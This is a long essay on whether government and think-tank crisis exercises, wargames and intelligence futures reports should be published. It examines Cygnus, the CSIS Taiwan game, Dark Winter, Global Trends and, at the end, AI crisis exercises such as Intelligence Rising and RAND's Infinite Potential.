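There is some evidence that a public warning wouldn't have been enough. In her official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, published in 2010, Deirdre Hine said a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. That warning was public for the next decade, and the government still didn't build the capacity. But Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective" overall, which gave journalists little reason to dwell on the warning. Cygnus's conclusion was much blunter. As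 late as 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the UK was one of the best-prepared countries in the world, and front-page coverage of the Cygnus report would have made that harder to believe.

Scotland worked from the same 22 lessons and had 8 incomplete when the pandemic struck, compared with 14 for the UK a few months later. Each government kept its own count, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that effort varied a good deal for reasons other than secrecy. South Korea and Taiwan prepared much better than either, but they had learned from real outbreaks, so their preparation isn't evidence of what a published exercise would have achieved.

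Publishing Cygnus would probably have put some pressure on the government over social care. It would have done less for testing or quarantine, which the exercise barely touched. Alice was much smaller, but publishing it might have been more useful.

### Groupthink and the three-month rule

Hallett used the word "groupthink" to describe the advice ministers received. She found that advisers didn't have enough freedom to dissent and that outsiders rarely challenged them in any significant way. Ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and didn't question it enough.

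The exercises shared an assumption that the virus would spread. Hallett describes a striking difference between Britain and East Asia, where planners believed that the right infrastructure could halt a virus. An exercise that starts in week seven takes for granted that nobody has halted it, so the participants could argue about hospital beds for three days without having to defend that premise.

Publication alone might not have exposed the neglect of prevention. The government's 2011 flu strategy had the same flaw, and it had been public for years. This is presumably why Hallett wants red teams of outside experts to challenge the planning of each exercise, rather than relying on critics to read the report.

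She also recommends that the four governments of the UK publish a report on every civil emergency exercise within three months of its end. An action plan stating who will do what should follow within six months. The reports and plans would go into a single online archive for everyone who works on emergencies. Governments could withhold material on national security grounds, an exception they might easily claim for an exercise about an AI-driven cyberattack.

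Under these deadlines, the action plan for Cygnus, which ended in October 2016, would have been due in April 2017. The board's outline work plan is dated that month, so a deadline would not have produced a plan any sooner. But publication would have let outsiders see the target of finishing everything by early 2018, and notice when the government missed it. They still wouldn't have known that the plan left out three things ministers had asked for, because the record of the ministers' meeting was confidential.

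The rule also covers only a summary of the findings, lessons and recommendations, so a government could comply and still withhold the briefing pack and the adjudicator's reasoning. The mistake about the one-hour cut-off in the finance ministry's payment exercise would then go uncorrected.

### Exercise Pegasus

The first big test of the new approach was Exercise Pegasus, a simulated pandemic that the government held in autumn 2025 with about 6,000 professionals in each phase. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026), a minister promised one major exercise a year and said the government would publish the findings annually.

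Reporting has been slower than Hallett wanted. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), live participation in the first three phases ended on 5 November 2025. Counted from that date, Hallett's deadlines were 5 February 2026 for the report and 5 May for the action plan. But in another answer on Parallel Parliament the following month, the minister said a single report would cover those phases and a fourth phase, on recovery, which the government planned for summer 2026. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, gives winter 2026 as the date for the full report.

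On the first count, a winter report is at least ten months late. If the deadline is counted from the end of the recovery phase, a winter report could just about meet it, provided that phase finished at the very end of the summer. Hallett's wording allows a government to postpone its own deadline by adding phases to an exercise.

The government acted on some lessons from Pegasus before publishing them, using early findings in the March strategy. That is much better than what happened after Alice. But without the report, readers couldn't tell whether the strategy followed from the findings or left out the awkward ones.

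Peers could criticise the parts of Pegasus that were already public. The government had published the timetable, so Baroness Finn could point out in the January debate that the exercise had taken place on separate days over several months, whereas a real pandemic is relentless and wears people out. The minister replied that focus groups and other methods had helped to make the exercise realistic, which didn't really address her point.

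## Published defence and health exercises

Baroness Finn had little more than a timetable on which to base her criticism. Some think tanks publish far more detail about their exercises, including the assumptions, the rules and the losses in each run, so readers can check whether openness brings the benefits its supporters promise.

### The CSIS Taiwan game

In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) asked whether China could successfully invade Taiwan in 2026. They ran their wargame 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The players acted as military commanders, and written rules based on past battles and weapons data decided most results. The designers settled the political questions before each run, such as whether Japan would let American aircraft fight from bases there.

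Three runs used a base scenario with the assumptions the designers thought most likely. China clearly lost two of them, and the third ended in a stalemate that was going badly for it. On average, the United States lost 270 combat aircraft and 17 ships in these runs, and China lost 155 aircraft and 138 ships. Two more runs used assumptions that helped the defenders, and the other 19 used assumptions that helped China. China took the whole island when Taiwan fought alone. It also won in "Ragnarok", which the designers built to find out what China would need to defeat the United States. Roughly, it needed Japan to stay neutral and American bombers to be ineffective.

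Cancian and colleagues worked in the open partly to give the public something it could check. Officials had been hinting for years that the United States did badly in classified war games against China. General John Hyten, then the country's second most senior officer, said that the American approach "failed miserably" in one of them. But officials rarely explained when the war was set or what the designers had assumed, and many of the leaked results supported programmes favoured by the agency that ran the game.

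They used only unclassified data, and argued that secret data can be worse because fewer people test it. For example, classified Air Force tests gave one air-to-air missile a 92% hit rate before it went to Vietnam, where it hit 13% of the time. They had an obvious interest in defending public data, but the missile still supports their point.

### What readers can check

Anyone who reads the CSIS report closely can find mistakes in it. One summary gives China's average aircraft losses in the optimistic runs as 290, but the figure in the report's own table is 18, and 290 is the combined figure for the United States and Japan. According to the executive summary, the same rules applied from the first run to the last, but a later chapter describes slight changes along the way. Players who knew the Pacific prompted one change to the forces by pointing out that the United States always keeps submarines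 in the Philippine Sea. None of this affects the main result.

The assumption about an American missile called the JASSM-ER matters much more. The United States would have many of these missiles in 2026 and far fewer purpose-built long-range anti-ship missiles. The base scenario assumes that the JASSM-ER has some ability to hit moving ships, although the public evidence is unclear. When the designers removed that ability, the defence became considerably harder. The project was very open overall, but the designers explain much of their reasoning for this key assumption only in an unpublished background paper, which is available on request.

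Another questionable assumption, about missile defence, made the defenders' job harder. In the base scenario, only about 6% to 7% of anti-ship missiles get through a ship's defences. In real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27%. The designers also tried a hit rate of 25%, and it hurt China more, because China had far more ships within range. Readers can work out the assumption's effect only because the designers published both versions.

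If the finance ministry's designers had listed the one-hour cut-off as an assumption and played one round without it, their main finding would not have held.

Omissions from a game are harder to see. An article in War on the Rocks complains that American wargames focus overwhelmingly on invasion, so the United States prepares for the war it would prefer to fight. Cancian and colleagues had said openly that they left out a blockade. CSIS later ran 26 blockade games for *Lights Out?* and concluded that a blockade would not be a cheap or safe option for China and could lead to a large war. It isn't clear that outside critics prompted these games, since the first team had already named the gap.

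Publication also didn't settle why the CSIS results look better for the United States than the classified ones. Cancian and colleagues suggest that some classified games are stress tests, that many stop after the first few days, when American forces are weakest, and that others depend on referees' opinions. These guesses are sensible, but outsiders can't check them without the classified reports.

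Publishing the game also opened it to interpretation in China. A columnist in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it "reckless public promotion" of an American ground invasion and said it could change Chinese assumptions overnight. One variant did place a regiment of US Marines on Taiwan before the war, but the authors recommended limiting the number of such regiments. The column may reflect Chinese propaganda more than the beliefs of Chinese officials. Still, it is the kind of misreading that people who favour secrecy worry about, though anyone who wanted to correct it could cite the full report.

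### Famous games and empty shelves

National newspapers and the television programme *Meet the Press* covered the public Taiwan games, and members of Congress played one. CSIS said that long-range anti-ship missiles should be the top priority for American purchases. But in September 2024 Schneider and Ganz observed that the United States had neither increased its munitions inventory nor committed troops to Taiwan. Taiwan hadn't significantly changed its defence plans either.

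This was a slightly unfair test, because the report was only twenty months old and missiles take years to build. The number on order would have been a better early sign than the number in storage.

Since then, a war with Iran has used up many of the missiles the United States did have. Park wrote for CSIS in May that this had opened a "window of vulnerability" until stocks recovered (*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, 2026). By August the Pentagon had moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). In November, Park found that some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short (*Munition Inventories*, 2026). Analysts disagree about how much this matters for Taiwan. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* argues that shortages are very unlikely to cause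 a war between great powers.

The lower stocks don't prove that officials ignored the games, because officials might have bought more missiles in response and then fired them at Iran. But the games' warning evidently didn't stop the government from using weapons it might need against China. In July 2026, a shortage of interceptors reportedly persuaded President Trump to call off a major attack on Iran, so a real shortage may have restrained the government after a simulated one had failed to.

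The warning is at least still being discussed. Nearly four years after the game, CSIS was still publishing figures on the stocks, and *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) reported CSIS's concerns about a war with China to a military readership. Somebody at the Pentagon who asked a colleague about the CSIS game would be unlikely to hear "never heard of it", as General Zinni did about Desert Crossing. Fame makes a game hard to forget, but senior officials can still reject it, as they rejected the secret Sigma games.

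### Dark Winter and the number ten

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack, in an exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. CSIS and a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University were two of its four organisers. According to the script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), the players learned about events through briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips. In the scenario, terrorists had released the virus in three states. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002), it had reached 16,000 people in 25 states and 15 other countries by the end.

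The designers had assumed that each patient would infect ten others. Small changes to this number greatly affect the size of the outbreak. If 100 people have smallpox and each infects ten more, the third generation of new cases will number 100,000, compared with 2,700 if each infects three.

Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, soon published a model that assumed a much lower rate of three infections per patient (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001, *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*). They concluded that the historical evidence couldn't reliably show an average above two. A commentary published by Fox News used their study to suggest that Dark Winter might have been "critically flawed".

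The commentary made stronger claims than the science supported. In December 2001 Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature* that a patient would infect four to six people on average, and 10 to 12 early in an outbreak. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* reports that they thought estimates of around two had overlooked how many people were already immune, and that estimates of 10 to 20 came from unusually bad outbreaks. According to a chapter published by the National Academies, a patient seldom infected as many as five others, even in the seasons when smallpox seemed to spread most easily.

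Ten was probably too high for an average, but it was defensible for the period the exercise portrayed, the first two weeks of an attack on a largely unvaccinated country. It was much harder to defend for later generations of cases, after people had started isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. Publication was useful because it let experts narrow and explain the disagreement, even though it didn't produce a correction.

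The criticism came early enough to affect policy. The government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine in November 2001, just as the CDC study was coming out, but didn't announce its plan to vaccinate people until December 2002, a year after both studies. The plan was to offer the vaccine to 10.5 million people in phases. Scientific American reported that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, of which Dark Winter was the gravest, and that some scientists saw little data to support vaccination on that scale.

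Public scrutiny had therefore challenged the number before the largest decision, but Dark Winter still helped make the case for the plan. It is hard to say how much, because the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 and officials' fears that Iraq had smallpox might well have led the government to buy vaccine and plan to use it anyway. Many health workers were unconvinced by the threat and worried about side effects, and only about 40,000 civilians were vaccinated.

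The exercise's format may have helped its assumptions outlast the criticism. Somebody who watched the fake news clips could remember them for years without learning the number behind them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security now states on its *Dark Winter* web page that the inputs used to model the attack's impact were fictional. The same reminder would have helped an official who heard in 2002 that smallpox could reach 25 states within a fortnight.

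### Exercises that seemed to come true

In October 2019 the same Johns Hopkins centre, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, held Event 201, an exercise in which a new coronavirus killed 65 million people. Covid-19 appeared in China a few weeks later, and by 24 January 2020 the centre had received enough questions to issue its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), which explained that the exercise had not been a prediction. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, was among those who still treated Event 201 as evidence that the authorities had known about or planned the pandemic, a claim that Science Feedback examined and rejected.

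In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, held an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in which terrorists released monkeypox in a fictional country called Brinia. The fictional attack took place on 15 May 2022. In the real May of 2022, monkeypox began spreading in several countries that rarely saw it. HKBU Fact Check (2022) found a Facebook post claiming that NTI had predicted the outbreak to the day. The broadcaster Glenn Beck discussed the exercise on 23 May, and Tech Policy Press counted more than 120,000 views on YouTube and 50,000 on Facebook. Those figures do not measure how many viewers believed the story.

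NTI called the timing "purely a coincidence". Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* explains the earlier case better, calling it "neither coincidence nor conspiracy". Organisers choose diseases that experts already worry about. Nigeria had been dealing with monkeypox since 2017, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 had made coronaviruses an obvious choice. If enough organisations rehearse plausible outbreaks, one of them will eventually hold an exercise shortly before a similar real outbreak.

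### Would secrecy have prevented the rumours?

These exercises couldn't have become evidence for a conspiracy if nobody outside had ever learned of them, but conspiracy theories about new diseases don't need an exercise. Foreign Policy's *Kremlin Claims Monkeypox Could Be a Secret U.S. Bioweapon* (2022) reports that Russian officials and state media suggested in 2022 that American military laboratories had engineered monkeypox. They could have made that accusation even if NTI had never held its exercise.

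Secrecy could also have made things much worse. A participant might have revealed in March 2020 that the Gates Foundation had helped to hold a secret rehearsal of a coronavirus pandemic five months earlier. Fact-checkers would then have had no published scenario to compare with the rumours, and the organisers would have had to explain why they had hidden the exercise. The British government had a mild version of this problem when newspapers accused it of burying the findings of Exercise Cygnus. Some people find the idea of a hidden document so attractive that they present public ones as hidden. Worthy News' *Monkeypox Spreads Year After Global Exercise* (2022) described NTI's report as "obtained", although NTI had launched *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* at a public online event.

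Whether secrecy is worth the risk depends on the chance of a leak. Suppose a secret exercise that leaks damages public trust three times as much as one that was open from the start. Secrecy is then the better choice only if the chance of a leak is below one in three. It is optimistic to expect a chance that low for an exercise with dozens of participants from several organisations, especially since a real outbreak that resembles the scenario is likely to prompt a participant to talk.

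Other precautions take less effort. The organisers of Event 201 had said that it wasn't a prediction, which gave fact-checkers something to quote but didn't stop the rumours. NTI could have avoided the most damaging detail of its exercise by calling the day of the attack "day one" instead of 15 May 2022.

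## Intelligence reports about the long-term future

The organisers of Event 201 had to keep explaining that it wasn't a prediction. Intelligence agencies do try to look ahead, usually in secret. A well-known exception is Global Trends, a published series of futures reports, or official assessments of how the world may develop over ten years or more. The National Intelligence Council, a group of the US government's most senior intelligence analysts, wrote one about every four years to help each new or returning administration plan.

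According to Caixin Global's *U.S. Think Tank's Global Trends Report Makes Sobering Reading* (2017), the council wrote the first edition as political background for a defence review that Congress had ordered. The council says it has published the series since 1997, but according to a timeline from the consultancy SMA, the series began as a classified report and was public only from 2000.

The main reason for openness was practical. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council until January 2017, wrote in *Global Trends* (2021) that hardly any secret information helps when analysts look more than a year or so ahead. A spy might steal a plan for an invasion next month, but can't steal plans for 2040 that nobody has written yet. The council therefore needed outsiders, and it wanted them to argue. It introduced its *Global Trends* (2017) as "an invitation to discuss, debate and inquire further".

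For *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the council took a draft to meetings in nearly 20 countries and included foreign experts' reactions in the finished report. For *Global Trends 2040*, two editions later, contractors ran simulations and scenario exercises on the main uncertainties, according to its acknowledgements. The council also consulted high-school students in Washington and scholars with views as far apart as those of John Ikenberry and John Mearsheimer. It said such conversations helped it find its "biases and blind spots", but it didn't name any in the foreword.

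The 2012 edition offers better evidence of a correction. Readers, especially overseas, had complained that earlier editions didn't say enough about how the United States itself would affect the world, which they could do only because they had those editions. The council added a chapter on the subject.

### What the council said about pandemics and AI

In 2008 the council warned that a new, highly transmissible respiratory illness could cause a pandemic by 2025. It expected tension within and between countries as governments struggled to control the movement of people trying to avoid infection. The blogger grizzom (2021) reposted the passage during Covid-19 in *Potential Emergence of a Global Pandemic (2008)*.

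Four years later it listed a severe pandemic among its "black swans", events that would cause large-scale disruption. It thought a new respiratory pathogen that killed or incapacitated more than 1% of its victims could cause millions of people to suffer and die worldwide in under six months. It also said nobody could predict which pathogen would be next. British planners could have read this almost four years before Exercise Cygnus, but their strategy still concentrated on flu.

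These warnings were good but left a lot out. In *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, the council admitted that it had imagined pandemics without "a full picture" of how disruptive one could be.

The council was slower to notice AI. The summary of the 2012 edition singled out four technology fields: information technology, manufacturing and automation, resources, and health. Robots appeared under manufacturing, partly as a threat to low-skilled jobs, but AI wasn't yet a field of its own, though it was by 2021. In *Structural Forces*, a chapter of the 2021 edition, the council expected AI to benefit "almost every aspect of life" by 2040. It discussed lost jobs, surveillance, faked video and the danger that AI weapons would escalate a conflict by accident. It also defined artificial general intelligence as a system that may match or exceed a person's capacity to understand and learn, but the text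 gave no date for it. Much of what the council expected by 2040 had arrived by 2026, so it seems to have underestimated the speed of AI progress, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

The early editions contain some plain mistakes. The Washington Times (2012) looked back at the 1997 edition, which covered the years to 2010. The council had expected North Korea to be transformed and military tension on the peninsula to end. It didn't foresee the Asian financial crisis, which began that year, or the global one in 2008. In the next edition, it expected terrorists to keep attacking American military and diplomatic facilities abroad, but didn't mention al-Qaeda. It also thought the world economy would return to the high growth rates of the 1960s. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had criticised the series, said the usual error was to treat the conventional wisdom of the day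 as a guide to the distant future.

### Why nobody can give the series a score

The National Intelligence Council commissioned academics to review the first four editions of *Global Trends*, and summarised their conclusions in *Track Record of Global Trends Works*. The council called the review positive overall. The reviewers thought the council had been right about the direction of change, with China rising and Russia declining, but had tended to underestimate its speed. They also thought the council had taken America's central role for granted, and suggested more wargames to explore how countries might react at a turning point.

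The academics counted Russia as a success, referring to its power relative to other countries. The Washington Times counted it as a failure because of a forecast that the Russian government's loss of authority at home wouldn't be easily reversed, which Vladimir Putin then reversed. Both judgements are defensible, so a critic could make the series look better or worse by choosing which sentences to score.

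Many of the sentences can't be scored. The council says it doesn't try to predict the future, and its 2008 pandemic passage describes what would happen if a disease emerged, without giving a probability. Even if it had correctly said that a pandemic was likely by 2025, that would have been only modest evidence of skill, because there had been three flu pandemics in the previous 90 years, and that rate alone suggested a chance of a little over 40%.

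Other retrospectives are inconclusive. Pavgi (2014), in *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, asked whether anyone can predict chaos and answered, "sort of". James Wirtz and Roger George identified several biases in the 2008 edition. According to *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), they complained that scholars and officials had spent relatively little time working out why such reports succeed or fail.

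The White House staff who draft the president's national security strategy typically rely on the Global Trends reports, according to *The United States' difficulty in accepting multipolarity*, from the EU's security think tank, EUISS. But staff can use a report for background without changing policy because of it. In *Why intelligence based foresight has lacked impact*, Meyer argues that leaders' willingness to listen matters more than the quality of the analysis. The warnings he says proved right include a 1990 American estimate on the break-up of Yugoslavia, and German intelligence's view in 2020 that a second Taliban emirate was the most likely long-term outcome in Afghanistan.

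### Secret forecasts that researchers could score

The best evidence about the accuracy of written intelligence comes from secret reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied reports by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts rated the likelihood of most of their forecasts from 0 to 10. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

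Mandel and Barnes collected 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were straightforward forecasts. They excluded forecasts without numbers, forecasts too vague to check, and a few others, which left 1,514. Two experts from outside the division then established what had happened.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.074. Always guessing the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.24. The tournament scores given earlier use a version of the measure that produces scores twice as large, so the Canadian analysts' average is equivalent to about 0.15 on that scale. The Good Judgment Project's public forecasters achieved the same score, though on completely different questions.

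The analysts were also well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as they predicted. When they erred, they were too cautious, particularly on hard or important questions. When they gave an event a 75% chance, 90% would generally have been more accurate. Mandel and Barnes found that adjusting all the forecasts in this way cut the average calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They fitted the adjustment to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

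The analysts' accuracy doesn't seem to come only from easy questions, such as whether a country will start a war in the next six months, when most won't. They did better on the forecasts that experts rated easier, but they also did well on the harder ones. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and scored 2,013 that used words such as "likely". It found no evidence that easy topics explained the results. The analysts were as accurate in their key judgements as elsewhere.

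Adding back the forecasts that Mandel and Barnes excluded would make the score somewhat worse. When they counted the ones without numbers as 50% guesses, the score rose to 0.097, which is still very good.

Closed analysis can therefore be accurate. Mandel and Barnes think it helped that the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers, though they had no comparison group without such pressure. The finance ministry's payment exercise was less demanding, because nobody had to defend the one-hour cut-off. The analysts forecast only up to about a year ahead, so their record can't show whether a secret report on 2040 would be accurate.

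Few agencies could repeat the study with their own files, because analysts seldom give numerical probabilities and nobody routinely records what happened. Even in Canada the numbers appeared only in internal drafts, so senior officials who read the finished reports couldn't have scored the forecasts themselves. American officials had wanted such scores for decades. *How good is your batting average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes early post-mortems on important estimates, which looked for the most significant gaps in the agencies' knowledge.

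When a report gives no numerical probabilities, researchers have to guess what its authors meant. One team compared American intelligence reports with the classified prediction market by asking analysts to read the reports and infer the probabilities. Mandel later pointed out that the inferred figures closely followed the analysts' own opinions. The analysts' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's. The reports may have seemed weak partly because the analysts had difficulty interpreting them.

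The Canadian study also disclosed the quality of intelligence without publishing the intelligence itself. Mandel and Barnes published the scores but disguised the subjects with names such as "Country X" and "Group Y".

### The edition that never came out

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that produced Global Trends. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* reported the closure among cuts that would reduce her office's staff from nearly 2,000 to about 1,300. Gabbard also dropped the 2025 edition of Global Trends, which the group had already drafted.

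ODNI, Gabbard's office, gave the official reason in a fact sheet. Her team had reviewed the draft and found that it broke "professional analytic tradecraft standards" to promote a political agenda that supposedly "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The fact sheet lists estimated savings for several other cuts but not for this one, so money doesn't seem to have been the main reason.

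Those are serious charges, but they need different evidence. A draft breaks analytic standards if, for example, its authors hide their uncertainty or ignore other explanations. Conflict with the president's priorities isn't evidence of that, because an honest analyst may conclude that a priority is mistaken. The fact sheet quotes nothing from the draft and doesn't say which standards the draft broke.

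Former officials told the *New York Times* that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had pursued a political agenda, but he wasn't a neutral judge, since much of the work on such a report is done under the outgoing administration. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column reposted by QOSHE, Paul Pillar defended the series by citing its early warnings about pandemics and migration. His defence relies on famous successes, and good earlier editions wouldn't prove that this draft was sound.

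Outsiders can't check either side's account without the draft. The 2021 edition is public, and in it the council promised to explain its reasoning, consider how it could be wrong and avoid advocating policies. If Gabbard's office had released the draft annotated with its objections, readers could have judged whether the council had abandoned those rules.

The council still helps write the public annual threat assessment, which describes dangers to the United States and its interests (ODNI, 2026), but that report is no substitute for a study of the next twenty years. Reviving Global Trends would take a new team and months of work, and the council has since lost more people. Griffin, in the intelligence history newsletter *Estimating the estimators*, describes further cuts in 2026, after Gabbard had resigned, and the departure of the official responsible for the council and reportedly several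 of its senior staff.

### Britain's ecosystem assessment

A British report fared slightly better. In January 2026 the government published *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026), a 14-page assessment. The environment department was its official author, but CMScoms' *Biodiversity loss emerges as national security threat* (2026) reported that it was understood to have come from the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers.

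The UK government had planned to release its report on biodiversity loss and national security in October 2025, before a UN climate conference. The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds* says officials reportedly held it back because its conclusions were "too negative". It came out after Ruth Chambers of Green Alliance, an environmental think tank, made a freedom-of-information request. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse* also describes a reported delay by Downing Street. *The Times* reported that a fuller version contained warnings about mass migration, so the public may have received only part of the analysis.

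The published part states with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse. It describes a "realistic possibility", defined as a probability of about 40% to just under 50%, that some, such as the coral reefs of South East Asia, will start to collapse from 2030. It also states that, unless Britain made its food supply much more resilient, it would be unlikely to maintain that supply if ecosystem collapse made countries compete for food.

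Because the authors define their terms, readers can find problems:

- One passage has some ecosystems possibly starting to collapse "by 2030 or sooner", and another has them starting "from 2030". Those are different forecasts.
- The summary gives the timing for coral reefs low confidence, while a later list gives it medium confidence.
- The authors say they are assessing a reasonable worst case, so it isn't always clear whether "highly likely" refers to the world or to the worst case.

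None of this refutes the main warning, which rests on a large scientific literature that anyone can read. But the delay did not improve the document's accuracy. A note in the published version says that scientists had updated some of the research it cites since it was drafted.

Publication also gave people something to act on. The House of Commons Library (2026) records that a petition for a national briefing on climate and nature risks received more than 130,000 signatures, with a parliamentary debate on the petition scheduled for 16 November. The petitioners might have organised without the assessment, but they would have found it harder to ask ministers about its findings.

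### Pressure on public and secret reports

Publishing a futures report gives politicians an extra reason to interfere with it. A paper on climate change might annoy a president who favours fossil fuels even if it stays secret, but publishing it also gives his opponents something to quote. If former officials are right about the 2025 draft, the council might have saved the draft by writing only for officials, but it would then have lost the foreign readers who improved the 2012 edition.

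Secrecy offers intelligence reports limited protection from political pressure. Lawfare's *Pulling Reports Playing Politics* criticises the CIA for retracting finished assessments that a senior official had dismissed as related to diversity and inclusion. One was about women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist movements. A government can apply the same pressure to a classified report, and fewer people can object.

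Outsiders could at least tell that the public reports were missing, because Global Trends had appeared around the start of each presidential term for more than two decades and Britain's assessment had a planned release date. Chambers could request a document because she knew it existed. When a secret report disappears, outsiders usually don't know when to expect it or what title to request.

People outside the government may depend on a leak to learn what an intelligence report concluded. In March 2026 the *Washington Post* revealed that the National Intelligence Council had judged even a large-scale American assault unlikely to oust Iran's clerical and military establishment. Without the leak, nobody outside the government would have known to ask whether President Trump had been briefed on that judgement before he launched the operation against Iran. According to Griffin, the administration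 wouldn't say whether he had.

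## AI crisis exercises since 2020

Universities and think tanks run many AI exercises and want people to read the results, so outsiders can find out much more about them than about the judgement on Iran, which became public only through a leak. The two main series are Intelligence Rising, which grew out of role-playing sessions at Oxford and Cambridge, and RAND's Infinite Potential. The AI Futures Project and the US cyber agency have also held exercises.

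### When the designer is also the referee

In Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team decides how to spend its research effort, which moves it along a preset path towards more powerful AI. It also chooses up to two other actions, such as spying on a rival or proposing a treaty. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then decides what happens.

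Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies typically sided with their own governments, and the side losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Teams struggled to reach agreements and often deceived each other even when they had one.

These patterns are worrying, but the evidence for them is thin. The facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games, and wrote reports for clients on about a quarter of the games. At least about 15 games had neither, so part of the evidence is what three people remember of games they ran up to four years earlier.

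Those three people also helped to design the game and write the study, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. This matters more than it would in the CSIS game about Taiwan, where written rules settled most results, because in Intelligence Rising the facilitator decides how safe a team's advanced AI turns out to be. The three facilitators report that running the game they had helped to design made them much more worried about an AI race leading to war.

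Another pattern in the games is that China deals with catastrophic risk more consistently and rationally than the United States. Of the 35 games whose country is known, 21 were in the UK, 7 were in the US and none was in China, so the pattern is probably better evidence of how British and American players imagine Chinese leaders than of how those leaders would act. Proud Prophet had the same problem because Americans played the Soviets.

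The players also had much in common. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and all five conference games took place at events of the Effective Altruism community, where concern about AI risk is widespread. Of the other 38 games, 22 were for students, academics or people on training courses, and only four were for AI companies. In 39 of the 43 games, at least some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so most groups had some expertise. But people who know each other and read the same things are likely to share blind spots.

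As a useful safeguard, the study's fourth author, who hadn't run any of the games, had each of the three facilitators write down answers separately before they compared notes. This helped less than it might have, because the facilitators had been sharing lessons for years.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclosed nearly all of these weaknesses themselves, which shows the value of publishing methods. A reader who saw only the list of patterns, with its "often" and "generally", would have trusted it more. Their account also lets readers catch a small error in the total number of games, which is given as 38 although 22 paid games and 17 free ones make 39.

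### Counting RAND's exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and simpler. Ten to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something close to it. Girven, who works on the series, reported around October 2025 that RAND had run 52 of these sessions, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Those totals imply about 13 players per session, which is consistent with the stated group size.

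Two RAND web pages, *"Day After" AGI Games* and *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, claim "hundreds" of simulations, but neither breaks the number down.

By November 2026 RAND had published at least six after-action reports, four of which cover a total of 46 runs. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the other reports would have to cover more than 150 runs for the record to be complete, which seems unlikely. Some of the unreported sessions may have been demonstrations or may still await a report, but readers can't tell whether the runs RAND wrote up were typical.

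More than half of those 46 runs come from one report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), which draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers. The games' premise, that advanced AI causes profound economic disruption, had partly given them this answer, so their agreement is less informative than their views on what the government should do about it.

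*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it already. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Such disagreements can be more useful than agreement. A government can learn from this one that it needs to settle the question of first-mover advantage before a crisis, whether or not China ever starts such a project.

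### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

RAND discloses more about its Robot Insurgency scenario than about any other. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that the players act as the president's senior national security team and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

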